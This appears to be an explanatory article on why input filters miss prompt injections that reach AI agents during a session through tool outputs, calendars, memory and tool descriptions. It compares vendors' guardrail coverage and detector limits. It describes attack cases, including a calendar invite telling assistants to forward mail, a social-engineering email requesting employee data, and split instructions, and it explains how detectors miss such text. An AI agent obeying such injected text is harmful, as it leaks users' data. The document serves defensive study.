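# Why AI input filters miss prompt injections that arrive during an agent's session

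## How new text reaches an agent after the user's first message

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no right to give it orders. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test environment for such attacks, attributes the weakness to the fact that these models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

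OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes early AI systems as conversations between one user and one AI. In that setting, an attack had to come through the user's text box, so the obvious defence was an input filter, which checks the user's message before the model receives it. Companies often market products with such filters as AI firewalls or guardrails. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools (such as a mail search, a web browser or a calendar), reads the results and decides what to do next. It therefore keeps taking in text that the user did not write and may never have looked at, which a filter on the user's message does not check.

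### The agent loop

A language model needs other software to open a mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Engineers call the program that manages these exchanges the harness.

A session is one run of the agent, from the user's first message to the end of the task. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. The harness runs any tool calls, appends their output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account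 of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next step. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, formally defines it as the user's task plus the full history of the interaction so far. The context at step t+1 is therefore the context at step t plus the tool calls made at step t and their results. An input filter runs on the user's task before step 1, when the harness has not yet fetched any of the text that the tools will return.

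### One task, eleven texts

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's email and book half an hour with Maria this week. The day before, a stranger sent the user a calendar invitation whose description tells AI assistants to forward some of the user's mail. The user has not opened the invitation, but it appears in the calendar like any other entry.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this route against Google's Gemini assistants. Their attacker sent an email or an invitation and waited until the user asked the assistant about emails or events. So the example is realistic, at least for assistants of early 2025. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

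In order, these texts enter the context:

| | Text | Who wrote it | Does a check on the user's message see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | The developer | No |
| 2 | Tool descriptions for mail and calendar | The developer or the tool's supplier | No |
| 3 | Saved notes from earlier sessions, if the product keeps them | The model, from earlier material | No |
| 4 | "Summarise today's email and book half an hour with Maria" | The user | Yes |
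| 5 | Call to the mail tool | The model | No |
| 6 | Today's emails | Whoever sent them | No |
| 7 | Call to the calendar tool, to find a free slot | The model | No |
| 8 | This week's calendar entries, the stranger's among them | The user, colleagues and the stranger | No |
| 9 | Call to book the meeting, or a call that the stranger wanted | The model | No |
| 10 | The tool's confirmation | The tool | No |
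| 11 | Final answer to the user | The model | No |

The filter checks only one of the eleven texts, the user's request, and correctly passes it because nothing is wrong with it. The hostile sentence arrives in row 8, and the model chooses row 9 with rows 1 to 8 in its context. If the user then types a follow-up question, the filter can check that message too, but row 8 is still in the context because the harness sends earlier messages and tool outputs along with every new turn.

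Row 4 is less clear-cut in software than in the table. Programming interfaces label each message with a role, and the "user" role covers more than the words a person typed. In Anthropic's interface, the application returns tool outputs inside a message with the user role. Codex, as Bolin describes it, inserts up to two user-role messages before the typed one. One contains instructions gathered from several sources, and the other describes the local working environment. A vendor's claim to screen "user messages" could therefore cover only the typed text, or also some or all of this other material.

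With some tools, the application developer also can't screen new text before the model reads it. Anthropic runs the loop for web search and web fetch on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the application receives any response. The developer normally sees the fetched text only afterward, so any earlier screening has to happen on Anthropic's side.

### Who wrote the text, and when it arrived

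Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing directly into the model's prompt. The paper showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could place instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and the researchers' own test applications. Its first key message was that retrieval opened new routes for injection, to which some systems at the time did not apply their input filters.

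The US standards institute, NIST (2025), adopted the distinction between direct and indirect attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker is the system's primary user in a direct attack, and a third party who can modify something the model will read in an indirect one. Indirect attacks often harm the primary user. Usage still varies, and OpenAI's consumer page uses "prompt injection" only for third-party attacks.

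The right remedy depends on this difference. For direct attacks, Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests throttling or banning users who keep trying. Banning the user in the calendar example would make no sense, because they only asked for a meeting.

Authorship says little, though, about whether an input filter gets a look at the text. That depends on when and by what channel the text arrives, and the two questions come apart:

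| | Arrives with the first message | Arrives later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| The user wrote it | The user types an order to disregard the developer's rules | After several harmless questions, the user leads up to a request that the model would have refused at the outset |
| A third party wrote it | The user attaches a supplier's document in which someone has hidden instructions | The agent opens the calendar and reads the stranger's entry |

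Some new text comes from the user's own later messages. NIST cites an attack called Crescendo, which spreads a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the model's restrictions) over a series of seemingly benign messages. A filter that runs only at the start of the session checks just the first message, while one that runs on every user message checks them all, though perhaps only one at a time.

A poisoned attachment comes with the first message, but a filter that reads only the typed words will pass "please summarise the attached" without opening the file. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website secretly adds instructions to a snippet that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. This attack is indirect by NIST's test, because a third party wrote it and the user is its victim, but it arrives in the user's own message, where an input filter can catch it. Only the calendar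 entry, in the bottom right-hand cell, is out of the filter's reach regardless of the filter's settings or quality.

Users of coding agents can easily overlook another source of text, the project's instruction files. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that Claude Code loads these files at the start of a session and includes their full content in every request. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger may have written those instructions, which are in the context before the agent calls any tool.

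### The routes for later arrival

More people can put text in front of an agent through web pages than through any other route. An attacker can place instructions on a page or in a social media post and wait for a search to bring them up. Greshake and colleagues note that search-engine optimisation can make the page more likely to appear, and that text hidden from human visitors can still reach the model. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a way of managing an agent's memory, points out that one attacker can seed many pages and compromise many agents without interacting with them, and that an innocent user triggers the attack just by asking for the page.

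Email and calendar invitations let an attacker send text to a chosen person. Text can also arrive through shared files, code repositories and the document stores used in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context. Someone who can add a document to such a store can affect the answers other people get. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), on the company's browser agent, lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages, and calls the total attack surface "effectively unbounded".

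Tool descriptions are another source of new text. A model needs a description of a tool to use it, and that description enters the context as ordinary text. Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other programs. An MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, according to Bolin, and Anthropic's software by default loads MCP tool descriptions only when the agent needs them. Tool descriptions can therefore arrive well after the user's first message, from a company the user has never heard of.

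Agents also receive text from other agents. In Claude Code, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, which the main agent receives as a tool result. If a web page has misled the subagent, a check on that result can examine the subagent's summary but not the page. Something similar happens when a long session nears the context limit and the harness replaces older messages with a summary. The model writes this summary, but some of its content may come from a stranger's email.

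Saved memory carries text from one session into the next, so an injection stored there can persist across sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, includes reconstructions of how assistants return memories to the model. Some add them to the end of the system prompt, while the one modelled on ChatGPT puts them in a separate system message. In OpenAI's API, the system role carries more weight than the user role. A line from a hostile document that was saved as a memory could therefore return in a more trusted position than the user's own request, and could be there before the user types anything.

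### What the error rates count

A developer can move the input filter to check text that arrives later, or add a second filter for that text. Anthropic recommends screening user input for direct attacks and separately passing each tool's raw output through a small classifier before the main model receives it. A product's label doesn't establish which of these it does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "AI firewalling" for an intermediary between the agent and the outside world, rather than between the user and the agent.

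Wherever the filter sits, it usually relies on a detector, a model that scores text for prompt injection and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which compares fifteen detectors, studies the setup where the detector screens every tool output. When the detector flags an output, the deployment either drops it or stops the task and asks a human.

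The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that the detector flags. One of Liu's test sets contains 432 injected tool outputs; a detector that flagged 324 of them would have a TPR of 75% and miss the other 108. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. Liu also has a set of 339 clean outputs, and 17 false alarms among those would give an FPR of 5%. Lowering the detector's threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR. A false alarm is serious in Liu's setup because the user loses the task.

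Attack success rate measures the agent as a whole, as the share of attacks after which it does what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues built 629 test cases in simulated workplaces, banks and travel agencies, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether money moved or an email was sent, to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. They did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. If the attacker's goal was achieved in 63 of the 629 cases, the attack success rate would be about 10%.

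The share of attacks that succeed depends on the model as well as the detector, so it can't be read as the detector's miss rate. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, includes a run in which the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro faced a fixed set of attacks with no detector. The miss rate was effectively 100%, but fewer than 10% of the attacks succeeded because the model mostly resisted them by itself. Debenedetti and colleagues also observed that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had taken hold, which makes an incapable agent look safe.

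The number of attempts also matters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports both the attack success rate and Success@N, which counts the attack on a test case as successful if at least one of N separate attempts works. If an attack works once in five tries, a single try will probably record a failure, while Success@5 records a success. Success@5 is more relevant when an attacker can send five invitations.

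## What product documentation says the filters inspect

Vendors' technical documentation for input filters often specifies which texts a check inspects and when in the agent loop it runs, so it is good evidence about coverage. It can't show how customers have configured a product or how well a detector performs on the texts it receives. Vendors also revise their documentation often, so a rule it describes may change within months.

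### The guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, lets developers attach checks called guardrails to an agent. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails run only on function tools, which are pieces of the developer's own code that the model can call, and only on those the developer has attached them to.

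An input guardrail runs only if its agent is first in the chain. Suppose a shop's support system has one agent that sorts requests and hands refund cases to a second agent. If the developer puts an input guardrail only on the refund agent, the guardrail never runs on those cases.

In the calendar example, an input guardrail lets the user's harmless request through. An output guardrail checks the final answer, but by then the agent has already made any tool call the stranger wanted. Only a tool guardrail can check the stranger's calendar entry before the model receives it. It runs after the tool returns and can replace the output with a rejection message or halt the run. It can also run before the tool and block the call.

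These guardrails detect prompt injection only if a developer writes a check for it. The SDK provides the points where checks can run. OpenAI's sample guardrails check for maths homework and text that resembles a secret key.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails also don't apply to hosted tools or to the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files. Hosted tools include web search, file search, the code interpreter and connections to hosted MCP servers. So when an agent uses the SDK's own web search, the results enter the context without passing through a tool guardrail. A developer who wants to screen web pages can write a function tool that fetches them and attach a guardrail to it.

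In May 2026 OpenAI listed two more exceptions. One is the handoff, the step in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The other is an agent that the developer has wrapped as a tool for another agent to call, for which the SDK did not yet directly offer tool-guardrail options. Human approval applies more widely. OpenAI notes that if a developer requires it for a particular tool, the run will pause for a decision even after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

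### What can happen before a guardrail trips

By default, the SDK starts an input guardrail and the agent at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. But OpenAI explains that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools when the guardrail trips.

An input guardrail can finish too late to stop a harmful action. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which covers a check from a separate library, reports a median running time of about 1.5 seconds with the default model. If an input guardrail took that long, while the main model took one second to request an email and the mail tool took a tenth of a second to send it, the email would be sent before the guardrail finished. Tripping the guardrail would then halt the run but could not recall the email.

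In blocking mode, the guardrail finishes before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends blocking where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel mode where speed matters more. The sample input guardrails in both of OpenAI's guides turn blocking on, so developers who copy them get the safer behaviour. The default is parallel mode, which developers get if they write their own guardrail and leave out the setting.

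The choice of mode affects attacks in the user's own message but not the one in the calendar invitation, because the guardrail passes the user's request in either mode.

### Products that can check tool calls and tool outputs

OpenAI's separate library, also called Guardrails, includes a ready-made injection check for agents. Developers use the check through a class that replaces the SDK's ordinary agent class. They add the check to a configuration file and must choose a model to run it and a confidence threshold.

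Before a tool call executes, the check uses a language model to compare the call with the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money to an unknown recipient, so the check stops the run. After a tool returns, the model compares the data it returned with the user's request, and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

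This second comparison looks for data that doesn't belong. OpenAI's list of things to flag includes private data and extra data unrelated to the request, but not instructions hidden in a tool's output. An instruction in a calendar entry to forward some mail might count as unrelated data. If it didn't, the check on the later forwarding call could still catch it. This description dates from November 2025, so the library may have changed since. Detection also depends on the model used. In OpenAI's benchmark of 1,000 synthetic conversations, most models caught nearly everything at a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4.1 nano caught nothing.

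Microsoft goes further and offers a check specifically for instructions in tool outputs. It says Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, can scan text at four points: the user's input, the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final output. Its injection detector, Prompt Shields, has one check for attacks by the user and another for instructions hidden in third-party content. The first runs only on user input, and the second runs on user input and tool responses.

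As of June 2026, Prompt Shields could therefore scan the stranger's calendar entry only if the agent was developed in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service and its guardrail included a control for tool responses. Scanning of tool calls and tool responses was still in preview. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its underlying model, and whoever set up that guardrail had little reason to include tool controls, because they have no effect on a model. If harmful content is passing through tool calls or responses, the first cause listed in Microsoft's troubleshooting advice is that nobody configured scanning at those points.

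The tool must also support scanning. Microsoft's documentation, in a version from April 2026, listed eight tools that did, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint, two Bing search tools, browser automation and OpenAPI, a standard way of describing web services. The controls had no effect on any other tool. MCP servers were not on the list, so the filters could have scanned data from a calendar connected through OpenAPI but not from the same calendar connected through MCP.

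Attached documents may also go unchecked. In the interface that many applications use to send conversations to a model, Microsoft checks the latest message with the user role. Prompt Shields is optional there, and Microsoft recommends that developers format the prompt so that the system can tell its parts apart. Microsoft says some controls on user input work only if the developer has marked embedded documents as documents. A developer who pastes a supplier's file into the message as plain text may therefore not get the document check.

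### Checks on calls to the model

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several companies through Amazon Bedrock. A developer can attach a guardrail to each model call, and Bedrock then evaluates ordinary message text and the model's responses. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, on Bedrock's interface for conversations, lists three kinds of text that the guardrail does not evaluate: the results that tools return, the tool definitions that the developer sends and the arguments that the model generates for a tool call. Tool results are excluded even though they reach the model through the calls that the guardrail is attached to, which a filter on the user's typing would not cover. The exclusions apply to every type of filter, including the one for prompt attacks.

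Developers can also narrow the coverage without meaning to. Bedrock lets them wrap part of a message in a block called guardContent, for instance to check only the newest message. If any message contains such a block, the guardrail generally skips all text outside these blocks, although some filters, such as those for banned words, can still apply to it. The guardrail checks the system prompt only if the developer wraps it. Bedrock can report how much text the guardrail evaluated, which was 39 of 72 characters in AWS's example. Another Bedrock interface uses tags similarly, and in the example in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the guardrail checks only the tagged user input for prompt attacks.

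Anthropic, whose models AWS offers on Bedrock, tells developers to deliver third-party content to Claude only inside tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. Bedrock's guardrail skips tool results, so it doesn't inspect content delivered this way. If developers moved the content into an ordinary message, the guardrail would inspect it, but Claude might trust it more. Developers can avoid both problems by leaving the content in the tool result and sending a separate copy to the guardrail.

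AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that external data can influence an agent before the model's guardrails evaluate that data. It provides code for three further checks: on incoming messages, on tool parameters before the tool executes, and on tool results before they return to the agent. The sample code submits tool results under the guardrail's output policies, so a developer who wants to catch injections has to make sure that prompt-attack detection runs there.

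According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a newer interface lets an application submit text at any point, including just after a tool returns. The service gives a score between 0 and 1 for each check but blocks nothing, so the developer has to set the threshold and write the code that acts on the scores.

How much of this a developer can use depends on who runs the agent loop. AWS runs it for customers of its managed Bedrock Agents. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, points out that they can put a check only in the code that carries out a tool call, where it can examine the tool's output but not the conversation that led to the call. Matsuzaki was writing for Datadog, which sells a guardrail for developers who run their own loop. AWS has been adding other places for checks. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's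 Cedar policies*, reported in July that Bedrock's guardrails could now block an agent's requests at a gateway.

Google's Model Armor also screens prompts and responses, but its coverage depends on the product that calls it. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, it screens only the user's initial prompt and the final response. Google Cloud states that this integration doesn't cover intermediate steps, so it misses everything an agent reads while working. When a developer's own application calls Model Armor through its API, it can check any text the application submits, but it only detects problems, and the application must handle the result.

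For agents that use Google's own MCP servers, Model Armor can screen tool calls and responses. In June 2026, Google Cloud listed 25 products whose servers supported this, including its BigQuery database. It says the project-wide settings that turn on screening don't apply to unsupported servers. On supported servers, Model Armor screens tool calls, their results and the error messages that tools return, since a malicious tool author could put instructions in an error. It doesn't screen the lists in which servers describe their tools, so hostile tool descriptions can still get through. It also doesn't screen notifications, streamed traffic or the resources that servers offer for reading.

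A broader option, in preview in May 2026, puts Model Armor in a gateway that carries traffic to and from agents. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, the customer can choose whether a detection blocks the content or only logs it. Model Armor offers the same choice elsewhere. In logging mode, a poisoned tool output still reaches the model after the filter detects it.

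Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists limits that apply even to the text Model Armor inspects. Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, so it can't evaluate a multi-turn attack like Crescendo as a whole. It also doesn't decode encoded text. For prompt injection, Google suggests starting with a high or medium confidence setting to limit false alarms, and recommends high for Gemini Enterprise. The high setting is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but Model Armor then flags only near-certain violations, so some attacks will pass.

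### A check at the edge of the network

Cloudflare runs a large network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It says its AI firewall, now called AI Security for Apps, sits between end users and the customer's application and analyses incoming prompts. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* states the aim as blocking threats before they reach the application.

In the usual arrangement, Cloudflare's filter can't inspect what an agent reads. The user's request passes through Cloudflare on its way to the agent, but the agent then contacts the calendar without going back through Cloudflare.

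The result could differ if the agent runs on the user's own device and calls the company's model through Cloudflare, because each new request would then include earlier tool outputs. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, Cloudflare runs detection on the entire body of a request when it doesn't recognise the format. That would include any tool outputs in the body. When Cloudflare does recognise the format, whether it scans tool outputs depends on which parts of the request it treats as the prompt.

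Coverage also depends on the customer's plan and rules. Cloudflare doesn't charge to find which of a customer's web addresses lead to AI systems, but it sells the injection score as an add-on to its Enterprise plan. Detection alone doesn't block harmful requests, and in Cloudflare's set-up instructions, the customer writes the rule that does.

### Coverage side by side

The dates in this table refer to the copies of each vendor's documentation. "Basic coverage" means what the check covers when the customer turns on the product in its simplest form.

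| Product | Basic coverage | Coverage the developer must add | Outside coverage | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | None until the developer writes a guardrail | Input to the first agent; final answer; calls and outputs of function tools | Hosted tools such as web search; computer, shell and file-editing tools; handoffs | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026; OpenAI, 19 Mar 2026; OpenAI, 19 May 2026 |
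| OpenAI Guardrails library, injection check | None until the developer configures it | Tool calls before they run; tool outputs afterwards | The user's message, except as a guide to the user's goal | OpenAI, 17 Nov 2025 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | User input | Documents in user input; tool responses (preview) | Tools that don't support scanning; agents from outside Foundry Agent Service | Microsoft, 5 Jun 2026; Microsoft, 6 Jun 2026; Microsoft, 9 Apr 2026 |
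| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, attached to Converse | Message text; model responses | System prompt; tool calls and results, through separate requests | Tool results, tool definitions and call arguments within Converse itself | AWS, 8 Nov 2026; AWS, 27 Aug 2026; AWS, 17 Jun 2026 |
| Google Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise | Initial prompt; final response | None | All steps in between | Google Cloud, 22 May 2026 |
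| Google Model Armor through its programming interface | None | Any text the application submits, one item at a time | Text the application doesn't submit | Google Cloud, 22 May 2026; Google Cloud, 26 Oct 2026 |
| Google Model Armor on Google's MCP servers | Tool calls, results and tool errors on supported servers | None | Tool lists, resources, notifications, streamed traffic; unsupported servers | Google Cloud, 1 Jun 2026; Google Cloud, 14 Aug 2026; Google Cloud, undated |
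| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Incoming requests to AI applications | A rule that blocks flagged requests | Text the agent fetches from behind the checkpoint, unless a later request carries it | Cloudflare, 21 Jul 2026; Cloudflare, 27 Aug 2026 |

In six of the eight rows, customers have some way to screen tool outputs. Other vendors offer this too. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 products, describes the former Lakera Guard, now part of Check Point, as screening tool calls, tool responses and tool descriptions. Many AI firewalls can therefore check what an agent reads, but the customer has to switch the feature on, connect it to the right tools and, for some products, write the code that acts on a detection. Microsoft points out that a company using several agent frameworks also has to rewrite the same policy for each one.

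The documentation doesn't show how many customers add checks on their tools. A bank and a start-up may both truthfully say they use Bedrock Guardrails, even if one checks every tool and the other applies the guardrail only to model calls.

### Screening tool outputs before the model receives them

Anthropic recommends screening each tool's raw output with a small model, which doesn't require any of these products. It suggests using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fixed answer format that the application's code can act on directly. The application returns the tool's output to the main model only if the small model finds no injection attempt. This works only for tools that the developer's own code runs, which excludes web searches on Anthropic's servers.

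Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its own products. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work, tool calls pass through proxies, programs that stand between the agent and the outside world. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, these proxies enforce rules on network and file access and can inspect what a tool returns before it enters the context. This description does not specify how much of the traffic Anthropic inspects.

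Anthropic wants tool results checked as rigorously as web pages, even when they come from a trusted tool. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a file containing injected instructions from someone's project into the context. Anthropic also argues for checking live instead of reviewing logs later, because once an injected instruction has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. It concedes that live inspection adds delay and isn't a perfect defence.

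In a small demonstration by Matsuzaki, an agent with Datadog's guardrail received a harmless request to summarise a GitHub report that contained a hidden instruction. The check on the user's request rated it safe, but the check on the text the tool fetched flagged an indirect injection. This supports the point about where checks are placed, but it was a single attack chosen by the vendor, so it gives no detection rate. The six checks in the run took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds each, adding more than ten seconds in total to a short task.

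Those seconds add up in longer sessions. An agent that makes 200 tool calls, with one check before and one after each call, needs 400 checks. At 1.5 seconds each, they would add ten minutes. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where its guardrails run, which would reduce the total to 20 to 40 seconds.

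## Why the text alone often does not settle the question

Even if a developer connects a detector to every tool, so that it processes the stranger's calendar entry before the agent's model does, the detector may still let the entry through. One reason is that detectors can process only a limited amount of text at a time. A deeper problem is that an injection can use the same words as an ordinary office request.

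### How a small detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors for tool outputs are small language models trained on texts labelled as injected or harmless. The fifteen that Liu compared have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models that usually run agents.

The detector splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them together. Its score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the default threshold for Liu's detectors was 0.5. A high score means roughly that the text resembles the injected examples from training. The score can be badly wrong. For example, a detector called PIGuard gave the top score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message saying that it had updated a password.

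In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, each one receives a single string of text and keeps no record of earlier requests.

The text also has to fit within the detector's input limit. For the detectors Liu used, that limit ranges from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and 512 tokens is a little under 400 words of ordinary English. For most of the detectors, Liu followed the makers' documentation and cut off whatever didn't fit. If the week's calendar came to 2,000 tokens and the stranger's entry came last, a 512-token detector would score only the first quarter of the calendar and never process that entry.

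Other detectors split a long text into segments, score each one and take the highest score. Meta's Prompt Guard uses segments of 512 tokens. A cut can split an instruction between two segments, but overlapping the segments reduces this risk. Sheltron, a detector built for agents, uses segments of 1,024 tokens that start 768 tokens apart, so any passage of up to 256 tokens falls entirely within at least one segment.

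Splitting harmless text into segments also raises the chance of a false alarm. A web page of 5,000 tokens makes ten segments of up to 512 tokens. If each harmless segment independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole page would have a chance of nearly 10%. The detector also scores each segment without the rest of the page, so a heading such as "Examples of fraudulent emails" can't affect the score of an example in a later segment.

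### The same sentence in two tasks

The sentence "Please forward the March invoices to Priya" might appear in an email from the user's accountant, after the user has told the agent to deal with the requests in that email. Forwarding the invoices is then what the user asked for. If a stranger wrote the same sentence and the user wanted a summary of the day's email, forwarding the invoices would be a data leak.

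A detector that receives only the text gives a sentence the same score whether it is an attack or a legitimate request, so it gets one of the two cases wrong. If the sentence appeared ten times and three of those were attacks, a detector that passed it would miss the three attacks, and one that flagged it would block the seven legitimate requests. More training on the text alone can't reduce the number of errors below three.

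When an email tells an agent to forward something, the user's request would show whether forwarding was part of the task. The author's identity would show whether that person was entitled to ask, but a name at the bottom of the email proves little because the author typed it. Earlier steps matter too, since the safety of an instruction like "Send it to the address in my last message" depends on what that message contained.

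Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, call this dependence on the request and the surrounding text a fundamental challenge, and note that most filters decide from the untrusted text alone. (This is Buzhao Liu, not the Zhuowen Liu who compared the fifteen detectors.)

The agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because some tasks require it to act on them. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent has read. The paper writes this as a = π(q, C), where a is the next action, q is the user's request, C is the material the agent has read so far and π is the agent's way of choosing an action. "Deal with the requests in my accountant's email" is such a task. An attacker can tailor an injection to the decision that the email was supposed to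 inform.

Detectors that treat any instruction as hostile raise false alarms on legitimate ones. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back advice such as "simplify complex sentences", which is phrased as an instruction but is what the user wanted. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a detector that looks for instruction-like content, acknowledges that the line between harmless and injected instructions is often ambiguous. Text about attacks can also cause false alarms, because a security paper may quote one. The detector in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) flagged 51.9% of a set of harmless texts chosen to be difficult.

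Filters can miss an injection when the attacker's instruction sounds innocent. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document, where it counted as a real injection. Protect AI's detector scored it 0.070, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003, all far below the threshold of 0.5. Protect AI's detector had given the same instruction 0.523 when it stood alone, so the surrounding document cut the score to about a seventh. The Prompt Guard 2 scores depended mainly on how harmful the wording was, and a polite request to forward some invoices contains no harmful wording to detect.

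### Instructions spread over several outputs

An attacker can also divide an instruction between texts. Suppose a calendar entry gives a new address for the company archive, and a shared document says that staff should copy signed contracts to the archive. One is a contact detail and the other an office rule, so a detector that scores them separately has no reason to flag either. But an agent with both in its context might send contracts to the attacker's address.

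*Divide and Inject* (2026) tested whether agents would act on instructions divided between separate tool outputs. The attacks succeeded on average 40.7% of the time in one version of the test and 47.6% in another. The paper warns against attributing these success rates to the division alone, because the attacks had other features that helped them.

A developer could send the detector all the outputs together. But twenty outputs of 1,000 tokens each total 20,000 tokens, about forty times what a 512-token detector can process at once. If the detector splits them into segments again, the two halves of the instruction will probably land in different segments. A larger model can take in the whole session, but each check costs more to run.

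### Attacks that resemble social engineering

In March 2026, OpenAI argued that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people under false pretences. An early injection could be as blunt as editing a Wikipedia page to include orders for any AI that visited it. As models got better at ignoring such orders, attackers began to supply a plausible story.

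OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and lists tasks such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. It also claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to what it calls a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source for information about their new employee process.

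OpenAI says that AI firewalls do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, and compares catching them to detecting "a lie or misinformation, and often without necessary context". For example, a claim that the assistant has authorisation would be true in an email from the personnel department and false in one from a stranger, even if the wording were identical.

The argument is sound, but OpenAI offers little evidence for it. The 50% is an attack success rate for one email and one request, and OpenAI reports neither the number of trials nor any test of a firewall on this email. The email is also less subtle than it could be. It mentions what an AI assistant has permission to do, which colleagues rarely tell each other, so a detector could learn to treat that as suspicious. An attacker who knew this could leave the sentence out, though the attack might then succeed less often.

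### Giving the detector the task

A developer can supply missing context by passing the user's request to the detector along with the tool output. Several research groups have built detectors that use both.

Jia and colleagues sort tool outputs by whether they contain instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, or no instructions. Their detector uses attention values from the agent's own model, which measure how strongly the model connects each token of the tool output with each token of the request. On their benchmark, it missed at most 1% of indirect injections in any of eight subject areas, while Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100%. That gap probably overstates the detector's advantage, because GPT-4o generated the benchmark and the detector trained on examples produced the same way. But the detector also did well on the tool-use part of an older benchmark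 by other researchers. The method needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a closed model over the internet don't have.

Buzhao Liu and colleagues' detector, CAD, needs no such access and checks the tool output one sentence at a time. It converts the request and the full tool output into a list of numbers called an embedding, then computes the embedding again with one sentence removed. The difference measures what that sentence adds, given the request and the surrounding text. A small classifier uses this difference and an embedding of the sentence alone, and CAD deletes any sentence the classifier labels malicious.

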